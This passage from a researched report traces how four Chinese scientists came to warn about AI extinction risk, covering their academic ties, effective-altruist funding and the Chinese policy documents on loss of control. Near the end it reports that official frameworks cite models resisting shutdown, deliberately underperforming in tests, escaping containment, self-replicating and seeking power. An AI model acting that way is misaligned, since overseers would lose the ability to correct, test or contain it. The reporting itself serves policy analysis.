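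Yao was more worried about people. He said humans needed to solve their own problems before working out how to control AI, and asked how to stop someone from building a powerful machine and sacrificing others for their own ends. He said machines might try to change how people behave, then corrected himself and said their owners might want to, and could hide this in complicated software. He wanted agreement on governance before anyone built AGI or an arms race began.

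Four months later, Yao and Russell convened the Ditchley meeting, where both signed a statement that future systems might escape human control. By July 2024, Yao's language was much closer to Russell's. He told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said in the speech, which Singer and colleagues quote. He thought the destruction could come from either the nature of the machines or malicious people, so he had kept his earlier worry and added Russell's.

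This sequence is the best evidence that an academic colleague influenced any of the four, but it is far from proof. Yao may already have feared the machines themselves in June 2023 and chosen to talk about their owners instead. He could also have been influenced by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who were speaking out publicly that spring. The academic route was not entirely separate from effective altruism either, because donors from the movement had helped fund Russell's centre.

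### The joint institute in Shenzhen

The formal partnership between Tsinghua and Berkeley is a much weaker candidate for the role that community networks played in the West. The University of California's *Delegation of Authority* (2015) records that the Regents, the university's governing board, approved Berkeley's part in a non-profit joint institute on 23 July 2015. Tsinghua University records that the institute opened in the southern city of Shenzhen that October.

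The Berkeley-Tsinghua institute combined research with graduate teaching. Lab Manager's *UC Berkeley and Tsinghua University Launch Research and Graduate Education Partnership* lists its three planned initial research centres as nanotechnology and nanomedicine, low-carbon and new energy, and data science and the next-generation internet. Only data science has an obvious connection with AI, and research in that field need not address whether people might lose control of machines. The institute is not known to have produced any AI safety research. Russell's centre, a separate organisation, opened in Berkeley the following year.

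Berkeley has since withdrawn from the Shenzhen institute. A university spokesman, Dan Mogulof, told The College Fix, a conservative American news site, that Berkeley was giving up all ownership after a review that had begun nearly a year earlier. The site's article, *UC Berkeley to cut ties with Chinese university*, also reports that Berkeley had received $87.5 million from China for the venture. By October 2025 the US House Select Committee on the CCP was praising Berkeley for ending its partnership with Tsinghua, in *Universities Step Up, End China Ties* (2025).

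Six months later, Russell met Yao and Zhang in London for the fifth dialogue. Their cooperation evidently didn't depend on the partnership between their universities. The joint institute gave Berkeley and Tsinghua staff chances to meet, but there is no sign that any of the four scientists learned about AI risk there.

### Zeng and Cambridge

Zeng's main academic tie abroad is with Cambridge. On 29 October 2025 he co-chaired a session on AI governance in Beijing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a Cambridge programme on the future of AI (ANSO, 2025). Beijing Normal University says they also launched a research network on AI development and governance and issued a joint statement.

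All of this came more than two years after Zeng spoke about extinction at the Security Council, so it can't explain why he did. But he and Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-written an article on cooperation between cultures in AI ethics in 2020, a year before Zeng's survey on strong AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he had by then thought about extinction for years.

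That makes Cambridge a plausible source for some of Zeng's ideas, though his argument about ants has no obvious connection to it. The Cambridge link also shows that academic and community ties can be hard to separate, because the centre there employed professional academics but had many friends and supporters among effective altruists.

### What do they say changed their minds?

Bengio describes his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Before ChatGPT, human-level AI seemed so far away that he expected it to work quite differently from existing systems. He thought it was good that some people studied safety, but carried on with his own research. It never occurred to him that some knowledge might be dangerous. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures.

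Bengio's account is a reason not to assume that academic ties changed researchers' minds. He knew that people were working on AI safety and had no objection to it, yet for years this had little effect on what he did. A Chinese professor could just as easily have spoken at an event with Russell during the pandemic and remained unpersuaded.

None of the four is known to have published anything comparable. Yao came closest in July 2025, when he gave two reasons for taking AI safety more seriously: he thought AGI was arriving faster than expected, and AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

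Yao's second reason comes from his own field. Computer scientists can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order, but nobody can give a similar guarantee that a large language model will never help someone make a weapon. A theorist could find this alarming without reading LessWrong. But the problem existed long before 2023, so the speed of progress better explains why Yao spoke up when he did.

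Xue's deputy, Liang Zheng, made a similar argument within six months of ChatGPT's release. In May 2023 he told the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2023) about the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which regulators can't foresee what a technology will do before it exists, and once it exists, often find it is too late or too expensive to act. Liang was fairly relaxed about most inventions. He pointed out that carmakers fitted brakes before they sold cars in large numbers, and were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. But he thought AI might be different because it was developing too fast. He said ChatGPT had improved more in a few months of training than earlier systems had in years, so a possible danger could become a real one within weeks.

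Zhang sounded more cheerful. Asia Times reports that in a panel discussion with Yuval Noah Harari after ChatGPT's release, he said AI could improve people's lives if they used it properly. This is compatible with his signing the extinction statement, since someone can expect great benefits from a technology and still fear its worst outcome. But it suggests that he had not become pessimistic about AI in general.

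The timing of Yao's and Zhang's warnings fits the release of ChatGPT better than it fits any academic tie. Zhang had appeared with Russell and Tegmark years earlier, but signed his first known warning six months after ChatGPT came out. Yao had been in close contact with American computer scientists since the 1970s. Zeng doesn't fit this pattern, because he was running his survey in 2021, before ChatGPT. Xue fits only partly, because by 2021 he was chairing the advisory body that published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times, as Singer and colleagues point out.

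ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation either, because nearly every computer scientist in China heard about it and only a few signed a warning about extinction. Academic ties may help explain which ones did. A newly worried scientist who already knew Russell had someone to discuss the risk with, and could soon be invited to sign a statement.

### What did elite students think?

Western community networks also recruited young people, paid them and found them positions. If Tsinghua's professors had been doing the same, one of the first places to look for evidence would be among their students.

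Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students from 18 to 20 April 2024, split almost equally between Tsinghua and Peking University. They advertised on each university's private online message board and paid between 3 and 20 yuan per response. The research itself drew on movement networks. Corvino had earlier worked on AI governance under the Centre for Effective Altruism (Jamestown Foundation, *Nick Corvino*), and Li has interned at Concordia AI (Jamestown Foundation, *Boshen Li*). Corvino and Li took many of their questions from a Rethink Priorities poll of American adults.

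| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.6% |
| AI developers worldwide should pause large systems for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 25.7% | 60.7% |
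| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% |

Most students were not worried about extinction. When Corvino and Li asked them to rank its possible causes, AI with the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. When asked which risks from AI concerned them most, students chose surveillance or loss of privacy most often, but existential risk came second in first-choice votes. The two results are compatible, since someone may think AI is the least likely cause of human extinction and still regard extinction as the most troubling thing AI could do.

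In a YouGov poll that Corvino and Li cite, 44 per cent of American adults thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. The comparison is loose because the questions and answer options differed. Rethink Priorities got lower figures when it asked Americans about fixed periods, and those respondents also ranked AI last among the threats listed.

Students at Tsinghua, where Yao, Zhang and Xue all teach, were less likely than those at Peking University to think AI would ever surpass human intelligence. One might expect the opposite if the three had spread their concern widely through lectures and seminars. But Tsinghua has more science and engineering students, who may judge AI differently for reasons unrelated to their professors.

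The survey is still weak evidence about recruitment. A community network doesn't need to persuade most students. About 178 respondents agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and a reading group that attracted twenty of them would have been a success by the standards of most Western universities. Corvino and Li didn't ask whether students had taken a course on AI safety or wanted to work on it, and there is no similar survey from before 2023 to show whether opinion had changed. They also surveyed students at only two elite universities. The answers about regulation and cooperation with America may be less frank than the others, because they matched government policy and respondents had given their WeChat IDs to receive payment.

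### Training, money and jobs

Yao is exceptionally good at training and placing young people, and few people in the effective altruism movement could do as much for a talented student. His undergraduate programme, known as the Yao Class, has produced founders of some of China's largest AI start-ups. Other students have taken posts at Stanford and Princeton, and Yao has founded four AI institutes since 2018, according to TIME.

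But he built this system to produce excellent computer scientists, and so far only a little of it has gone towards safety. Of the ten recent publications on Yao's CV, six are about making AI better at reasoning or mathematics. Two are about catastrophic risk, the *Science* paper and a 2024 paper on a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The London signers later wanted to make such screening compulsory. A student who joined his group would be more likely to work on making models stronger than on ways to restrain them.

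There are a few signs of change. He Tianxing and Xu Wei, who have posts at both Tsinghua and Yao's institute in Shanghai, signed the 2025 Shanghai statement. Tsinghua IIIS reports that in March 2026 Yao and colleagues at his new College of AI held a seminar on safety with visitors from the Safe AI Forum. Professors normally draw younger colleagues into a subject this way, though a seminar offers much less than a career path.

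Corvino and Li wrote in 2024 that funding for dedicated safety research in China remained weak, and that the government had made no major investment in it through its national science foundation or pilot projects. But a professor with a general research budget can assign a doctoral student to a safety problem without applying for separate funding. Such students have less need of a specialized funder than young Western researchers without university posts did, but they depend on professors who may prefer another subject.

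Safety research in China did grow. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the six months before its May 2024 report, and identified 11 key research groups that wrote a large share of them. Singer and colleagues also describe a noticeable increase, including surveys of alignment methods and SALAD-Bench, which tests whether models will help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. In 2023, a LessWrong contributor guessed that fewer than ten people in China worked on technical alignment, but that guess either left out some of these researchers or was soon out of date.

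Universities were therefore training people in the field by 2024, with little help from a student movement like those in the West. It is unclear how much Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng contributed to this. ChatGPT made language models the most fashionable subject in computer science, and Chinese regulation gave companies a reason to study how to control what their models produce. A method that removes information about culturing a virus from a model can also remove information about a political scandal, so writing a paper on the technique doesn't show that a researcher worries about catastrophe.

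### Were they simply senior enough to be invited?

A simpler explanation for the four men's prominence is that they were already well known. Anyone in Britain or America who wanted Chinese names on a statement in 2023 would have thought of China's only Turing laureate, a former president of Baidu and a policy scholar who advises the State Council, and could have written to each of them without already being a friend. If so, their American degrees and their acquaintance with Russell are common features of senior Chinese academics of their generation and do not explain their prominence.

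Seniority explains part of what happened, especially the invitations to Yao and Zhang, but it explains less well what the scientists did on their own initiative. For example, Xue's institute organised a forum on governing frontier AI in Shanghai on 4 July 2024. Xue chaired the keynote session and Yao took part, according to Tsinghua University's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). Zeng was less eminent than the others when he began asking about strong AI, and his early interest is a more likely reason than his rank for the invitations he later received.

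Rank did not guarantee a place in the international dialogues either. Zhang Bo, Gao Wen, Gong Ke and Dai Qionghai are all senior figures in Chinese science or engineering and sit on the same academic committee as Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Russell. None of them is on the available lists of signers from the dialogues. Zhang Bo may have stayed away because he cares more about present harms. Gao's absence is harder to explain, because he had put his name to an article about uncontrollable AI two years before Ditchley. Perhaps nobody asked him, or he said no.

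## How far were effective altruist organisers and funders involved after all?

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell convened the first dialogue, but Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who were much less prominent, helped to develop it. Heide and McGurk later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series. The forum, the research organisation that first housed it and Russell's centre at Berkeley each received millions of dollars from donors close to effective altruism (EA). The four scientists were therefore not outside EA networks in the organisational sense. Zeng is the only one of them for whom the date of his first warning settles whether those networks also changed his mind.

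### The Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI

In October 2023 Heide was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British think tank with close ties to effective altruism. In 2021 the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave GovAI $591,000, which the Centre for Effective Altruism received on its behalf. The grant is on the public list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps Tallinn and a few other donors decide whom to support.

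Heide was also the press contact for the Ditchley statement, with a FAR.AI email address, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He signed the statement, as did Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, and Elizabeth Seger, another GovAI researcher. FAR.AI and GovAI supplied three of the 19 signers, and China supplied four.

FAR.AI mainly does technical research on the weaknesses of AI systems. It took on the Safe AI Forum in 2023 under *fiscal sponsorship*, an arrangement in which an established charity accepts donations for a project that doesn't yet have its own charitable status. FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the forum's independence to the second half of 2024, but its May 2025 announcement, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, reported that the move was complete. Both can be right, because a new charity may need months to take over all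 its activities. FAR.AI counts the Ditchley, Beijing and Venice meetings as part of the incubation period, so only the Shanghai and London meetings took place after the forum left. Gleave still sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, pays for most of them. Both publish records. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, for example, lists almost $12 million for Russell's centre. The forum has also had money from a donor with no obvious link to the movement: Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the dialogues. These are the grants that bear most directly on the dialogues and on the extinction statement of May 2023:

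| Recipient | Date | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | November 2019 | $200,000 | Good Ventures |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Good Ventures |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5,160,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety | February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Good Ventures |
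| Center for AI Safety | April 2023 | $4,025,729 | Good Ventures |
| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Good Ventures |
| FAR.AI | December 2022 | $625,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI | Probably July 2023 | $460,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI (general support) | April 2024 | $2,160,000 | Good Ventures |
| FAR.AI (events and outreach) | April 2024 | $1,800,000 | Open Philanthropy |
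| Safe AI Forum | Two grants, undated | $1,167,513 | Open Philanthropy |
| Safe AI Forum, through FAR.AI | 2024 | $580,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Safe AI Forum, for the dialogues | 2024 | $500,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Safe AI Forum, for the dialogues | 2025 | $300,000 | Packard Foundation |
| Safe AI Forum, for the dialogues | 2026 | $150,000 | Packard Foundation |

The grants to the Safe AI Forum add up to about $2.7 million. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn gave 83 per cent of that, though other donors may not publish what they give. Packard's grants are the only ones dated 2025 or later, so the mix of funders may be changing.

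Tallinn is closer to rationalism than to effective altruism. Through the same fund he has supported both the Centre for Effective Altruism and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. By 2026 Moskovitz was also giving through the fund, so the two men's funding is not entirely separate.

It is unclear who paid for the Ditchley meeting. The fund's list of Tallinn's 2023 grants does not mention the dialogues. But in the two funding rounds before the meeting, he gave FAR.AI about $3.6 million in general support, which a charity can spend on a conference without asking the donor. Some of the money may also have come from the Ditchley Foundation or from the Chinese laboratories that later co-hosted meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. In 2025, Tallinn gave $311,000 to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the London meeting the following spring.

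FAR.AI's biggest grant came too late to affect the early dialogues. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a copy of the funder's records, lists it as $28,675,000 over three years from September 2025. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI attributes its 2025 income to a diverse group of funders, but this one grant accounts for most of it.

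The Center for AI Safety received $10.6 million from Open Philanthropy in the seven months before it published the extinction statement that Zhang and Zeng signed. Part of that paid for other work, including a fellowship for philosophers. The statement can't have cost much to produce, so the money mattered mainly for keeping the organisation going. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy made an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of running costs.

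Open Philanthropy helped to launch Russell's centre in 2016, explaining that an academic centre could help to establish AI safety as a research field. A Chinese professor who met the centre's researchers at a conference would have met academics, but effective altruist donors had paid for many of them to be there.

These grants show that funders supported the organisers. But paying an organiser's salary doesn't mean choosing the words of a statement, and there is no sign that any funder saw a draft.

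### Concordia AI

The Safe AI Forum worked mostly from abroad, whereas Concordia AI was in Beijing. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, had been an investment banker at J.P. Morgan and a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian TSE* (2025). GovAI's *Brian Tse* adds that he studied at Harvard, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong, and that he wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles. He also advised several writers on AI about publishing in China.

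Concordia had early contacts with the Western safety community. Tse was an affiliate of GovAI, where Heide also worked, and in February 2022 one of Concordia's analysts spoke at a conference on existential risk in the United States. Around then, Concordia ran a series of lectures on AI alignment for a Chinese audience and translated English texts on alignment to publicise it. Speakers included Max Tegmark and Paul Christiano, an American researcher well known on LessWrong. This work was the closest thing in China to the outreach through which effective altruism recruited in the West, but there is no evidence that any of the four scientists attended the lectures.

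Much of Concordia AI's later work instead informed foreigners about China. It published a long English report on AI safety in China shortly before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where Tse gave it to other attendees. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China (no relation to the LessWrong post of the same name), reports on speeches such as one Yao gave in Paris. Describing Chinese scientists' concern to foreigners could hardly have created that concern, but a Western organiser looking for Chinese participants would have found such reports very useful.

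Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager at Concordia, handles its diplomatic work with the United Nations, the AI safety summits and unofficial dialogues between countries, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. She had earlier worked with Wang Jisi, a professor of international relations at Peking University, so Concordia's staff had Chinese academic connections as well as foreign ones.

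Concordia's funding is unclear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to it between 2022 and 2026, but that rules out only one fund. Concordia calls itself a social enterprise and once traded as Concordia Consulting, so some of its income may come from clients.

### Advice from one of the organisers

On 31 October 2023, the day the Ditchley statement came out, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which gives advice on how to run meetings like the one at Ditchley. The institute is a think tank with links to Rethink Priorities, which runs the effective altruism surveys. Heide had just helped to organise the Ditchley meeting, so the paper gives some idea of what at least one organiser was trying to do.

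The paper is about *track II* diplomacy, in which people from rival countries meet without officially representing their governments. Guest and colleagues drew lessons from the Pugwash Conferences and from the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists discussed the hazards of genetic engineering. They also drew on a series of AI ethics workshops that has brought together scholars from East and West since 2019. One of their sources on the workshops is Zeng's Center for Long-term AI. This suggests that Zeng was involved in such exchanges well before the Safe AI Forum existed.

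The paper discusses trust at length. It recommends that participants spend informal time together and discuss technical questions, which more often have right answers that people can look for jointly. They should also understand how little influence each of them may have at home. Otherwise a Chinese professor might feel deceived if an American participant's company did the opposite of what that participant had recommended. The organisers should keep who said what confidential, and perhaps some of the names too. They could still publish a summary showing each country that experts in the other are worried, which would weaken the excuse that the other side would never reciprocate precautions.

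People who chair the discussions are supposed to be open about their motives, because participants who discover those motives later will trust them less. It is unclear what the Chinese participants at Ditchley knew about FAR.AI's donors, although anyone can now look up most of the grants.

Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people who will engage constructively, for example because they are keen to work with others on AI safety. They want participants with varied opinions of the other countries, and some from third countries so that the meeting looks less like a contest between the US and China. They expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections than Americans and say this may limit what the Chinese participants can say, but they see no reason to exclude them for that.

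An organiser who followed this advice would mostly invite people who were already concerned, which fits the view that the dialogues gave a platform to scientists who had already made up their minds. But Guest and colleagues also list greater concern about AI safety as one of the two main benefits they hope for, so they wanted to change some minds too.

The paper ends with measures that participants might discuss, including licences for the most advanced training runs, safety tests before release, tracking of large computing clusters and better monitoring of AI incidents. The Ditchley signers had just asked for very similar measures. Heide or his colleagues may have brought these ideas to the meeting, or the meeting may have influenced the paper, which appeared eleven days after the meeting ended. Neither explanation is necessary, though, because the proposals were already common among Western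 specialists. Guest and colleagues advise organisers who bring proposals to let participants shape the result.

### Suspicion of foreign money

Guest and colleagues expected funding to be sensitive. Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism. President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared being attacked for dealing with communist stooges, while other groups stayed away because they found it too anti-communist. Guest and colleagues worried that participants in AI dialogues could likewise damage their careers by seeming to deal improperly with an adversary, or that officials might see the meetings as unauthorised attempts at foreign policy.

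They recommend foundations that have no strong association with a political party or with a hawkish or dovish line on the countries involved. Open Philanthropy could arguably pass that test. But a Chinese security official may care more that a foundation is American than that it is non-partisan. Since 2017, Chinese law has put the activities of foreign non-profits under police supervision.

Both sides have shown such suspicion over matters unrelated to the dialogues, including the reading group at New York University's Shanghai campus and Berkeley's partnership with Tsinghua. An American politician who disliked that partnership could easily object to a charity that brings Tsinghua professors together with Western AI researchers, and a Chinese politician could ask why American billionaires pay for meetings where Chinese scientists call for limits on AI.

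### Were the four already worried?

The grants don't suggest that any of the four scientists is a member of the movement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list from 2022 to 2026 shows grants to the organisations that invited the scientists, but none to Tsinghua or to Zeng's institutes.

Whether the networks persuaded the four depends on whether their concerns predated their involvement, and the dates are clearest for Zeng. His survey on strong AI and his warning at the Security Council both came before Ditchley, so the dialogues gave him a place to express views he already held. His Cambridge colleagues could still have influenced him earlier.

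Xue's first known warning, the paper later published in *Science*, appeared in the same month as the Ditchley meeting, whose statement he did not sign. He did not join the dialogues until the following March, in Beijing, so the Safe AI Forum probably didn't bring him to the subject. His committee's 2021 norms on human control show an earlier interest, but they are too general to show when he began to take the worst outcomes seriously.

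Zhang's first known warning was his signature on the Center for AI Safety's statement, so the dates can't show whether the center influenced his belief or only gave him a place to express it. He may have been worried for years and signed as soon as somebody asked, or he may have thought little about extinction until the request arrived. A one-sentence statement in an email seems unlikely to have persuaded a former president of Baidu, but it could have prompted him to decide what he thought.

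Of the scientists, Yao changed his language most as the organisers became involved, shifting his focus between June and October 2023 from the owners of powerful machines to the machines themselves. He must have agreed to be a convener before the Ditchley meeting, so the discussions there can't have first interested him, though conversations during the preparations might have. Russell is more likely than Heide or McGurk to have influenced him.

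Yao is also tied to these donors through biology. His 2024 paper on screening synthetic DNA orders describes SecureDNA, a system to which Tallinn gave $835,000 in the second half of 2023 and $1.5 million in 2025. The work was a natural use of Yao's cryptography because the system has to check an order without revealing the customer's design, and a cryptographer could work on that without having any opinion about superintelligence.

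## Why could they say this openly in China, and did the state listen?

Foreign organisers could ask Chinese scientists to sign a warning, but Chinese officials decided how freely the scientists could repeat it at home. In July 2024, Yao said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing. Premier Li Qiang addressed the conference in 2025, and Xi Jinping did so in 2026. Few people speak there against the government's wishes, so officials evidently found the subject acceptable.

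### How a professor becomes an adviser

Chinese officials get much of their technical advice from universities. Singer and colleagues explain in a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that academics bring officials ideas and news of foreign research, and often advise senior Party leaders. Universities generally have Party officials as presidents, and their research priorities follow the state's. A professor who wants to change policy therefore has good reason to present a danger as something the government can solve, and little reason to criticise its record.

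Xue has done this for years. Besides advising the State Council, he chaired the expert body behind the ethical norms that the science ministry published in 2021. His institute at Tsinghua makes recommendations on China's AI rules and studies those of other countries. He also led the drafting of a paper, published in July 2024, in which several Chinese institutions called AI safety a global public good. That September, Xue and other scientists used the same phrase when they met in Venice. The phrase is common in economics, so this may be a coincidence, but some ideas in the international statements could have come from Chinese policy papers.

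Tsinghua is close to the government and unusually open to foreigners. It trains much of China's technical elite, and Xi studied there. American educators influenced its founding, and it has kept partnerships abroad. A computer scientist there who worries about deceptive models has colleagues like Xue, who knows the ministries, and Fu Ying, a former diplomat.

Yao also had Xi's public approval. In June 2024 Xi answered a letter from him, and the government published the reply. Singer and colleagues describe the reply as praise for Yao's scientific work, so it isn't evidence that Xi shared his fears. But officials would probably hesitate to silence a scientist the president had just praised, and Yao gave his Shanghai speech the following month.

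### Warnings that suited official aims

The scientists' high standing protected them more because they mostly did not contradict official policy. By 2019 Fu had led work on a set of principles that included making AI safe and controllable. "Controllable" can describe a machine that people can shut down, or a chatbot that never produces text the Party forbids. Regulators at first cared mainly about the second meaning. Their 2023 rules on generative AI, which produces text and images, required safety assessments that dealt mostly with politically sensitive content. Scientists who wanted people to keep control of far more powerful systems were extending a principle that officials already accepted.

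The scientists also asked mainly for international action, at a time when Beijing wanted more say over global rules. In October 2023 the foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. According to MIRI, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Professors who told foreigners much the same thing were useful to the government, whether or not they were sincere.

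The desire for economic growth limited how far officials would go in restricting AI. After the pandemic lockdowns, leaders wanted AI to help revive the economy, and the final rules on generative AI were looser than the draft. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that could compete with the best foreign ones, both Li and Xi met its chief executive. Xue's gradual regulation fits this policy much better than the call to ban superintelligence that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed later that year, although the call wouldn't require China to stop before anyone else.

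### From Bletchley to Paris

The British government invited China to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 despite considerable controversy, and China signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers. China had no equivalent, and these institutes gave the scientists an example to copy.

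Several Chinese experts publicly welcomed the idea of one in June 2024, during a panel at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference. They were responding to Max Tegmark, a Western campaigner, so he helped start the public discussion, though the experts may well have been considering the idea already.

A month later the Communist Party adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" at its Third Plenum, where leaders set out economic and social plans for the next five years. The decision carried great authority but didn't specify which risks the system should cover. The Party listed the goal alongside public-safety problems such as pandemics, which suggests it had large-scale dangers in mind, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province then argued in *People's Daily*, the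 Party's newspaper, for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models under control. His article shows that at least one official took the goal to include frontier AI, but it doesn't establish what the leaders meant.

Over the following months several groups competed to become the national institute, and some set up websites that claimed the title. Zeng had announced a Chinese AI Safety Network in June, and he later led a new institute for the city of Beijing. When he spoke at the United Nations in September, one of his slides included the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of the Chinese name that the national body used when it appeared five months later, so Zeng probably knew about the plan or was involved in it.

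That body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), made its public debut in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. Fu, the association's most prominent public advocate, described it there and in the *South China Morning Post* as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes and said it was established with government support. Neither she nor anyone else explained which part of the government had given that support.

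### What CnAISDA does and lacks

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. It represents China in international discussions of AI safety and advises the government. Dividing the work among several institutions, as Canada, France and India had done, spared Chinese officials from choosing among rival groups. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little track record in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industry and balance the safety specialists.

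A 2025 study of CnAISDA found that it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. Some of CnAISDA's members tested models, for example to see whether the models would help a user make dangerous chemicals, but the association itself did not. In October 2026, MIRI still described it as China's own AI safety institute, led by Xue, Zeng and Yao. However, MIRI took those names from the 2025 study, so its description is weak evidence about whether the association has grown.

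The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris closely resembles the statements the scientists had been signing. It calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Yao and Xue had endorsed similar thresholds in Venice five months earlier. The Chinese version also mentions catastrophic and existential risks, but it calls for early warning without mentioning thresholds. The association's name also changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

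CnAISDA's supporters worried about catastrophe but still defended Chinese industry, which includes many of the world's leading open-source developers. In her article, Fu argued against Bengio, who has warned that releasing ever more powerful models openly could end in catastrophe. She accepted that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but thought their transparency made faults easier to find.

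### Loss of control in official documents

The clearest official statements about loss of control are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has had three editions since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw the first and released the second. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes these two editions. The third, which MIRI quotes, comes from the country's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI.

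| Edition | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control; the drafters could not rule this out |
| September 2025 | A sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence could come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle of governance |
| September 2026 | AI already shows a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", and might develop faster than people can anticipate or control |

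In two years, the drafters moved from describing a possibility they could not rule out to describing a trend they believed had begun. An expert commentary on the regulator's website interpreted the principle added in 2025 as a guard against threats to human survival. In 2026, the drafters also listed disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models. They discussed industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly in tests or escaped the systems meant to contain them.

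Some of this resembles the red lines that all four scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024, six months before the first edition. Self-replication and power seeking are on both lists, and the red lines also prohibit deception, which later appeared in the 2026 edition. Self-awareness is not among the red lines, but it was central to the Peking University article of 2021. These similarities don't prove that the scientists influenced the drafters. Replication and power seeking had been standard examples in English-language writing on AI risk for years, and by 2026 the drafters could find cases of deception in the companies' own reports.

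Top leaders took up the subject more slowly. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, held only its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and an emergency response system. Singer and colleagues expected July's World AI Conference to give an early indication of how seriously leaders took frontier safety. Premier Li called for a global governance framework there, but the passage MIRI quotes from his speech doesn't mention loss of control.

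Xi did mention it a year later, when he told the same conference on 17 July 2026 that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that measures to "forestall loss of control" needed constant improvement. He also called for AI to remain always under human control, in almost the same words that Xue's committee had used in 2021. The phrase may have reached Xi through his advisers, but it is general enough that any speechwriter could have come up with it.

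By then, regulators had included some of this language in guidelines, issued in May 2026, for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, which could include ordinary failures such as an office assistant deleting the wrong files. Chinese standards also allow companies to commission outside safety assessments, but this falls well short of the outside audits that Yao, Zhang and Xue had called for in the *Science* paper.

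### Who took part in the talks with America?

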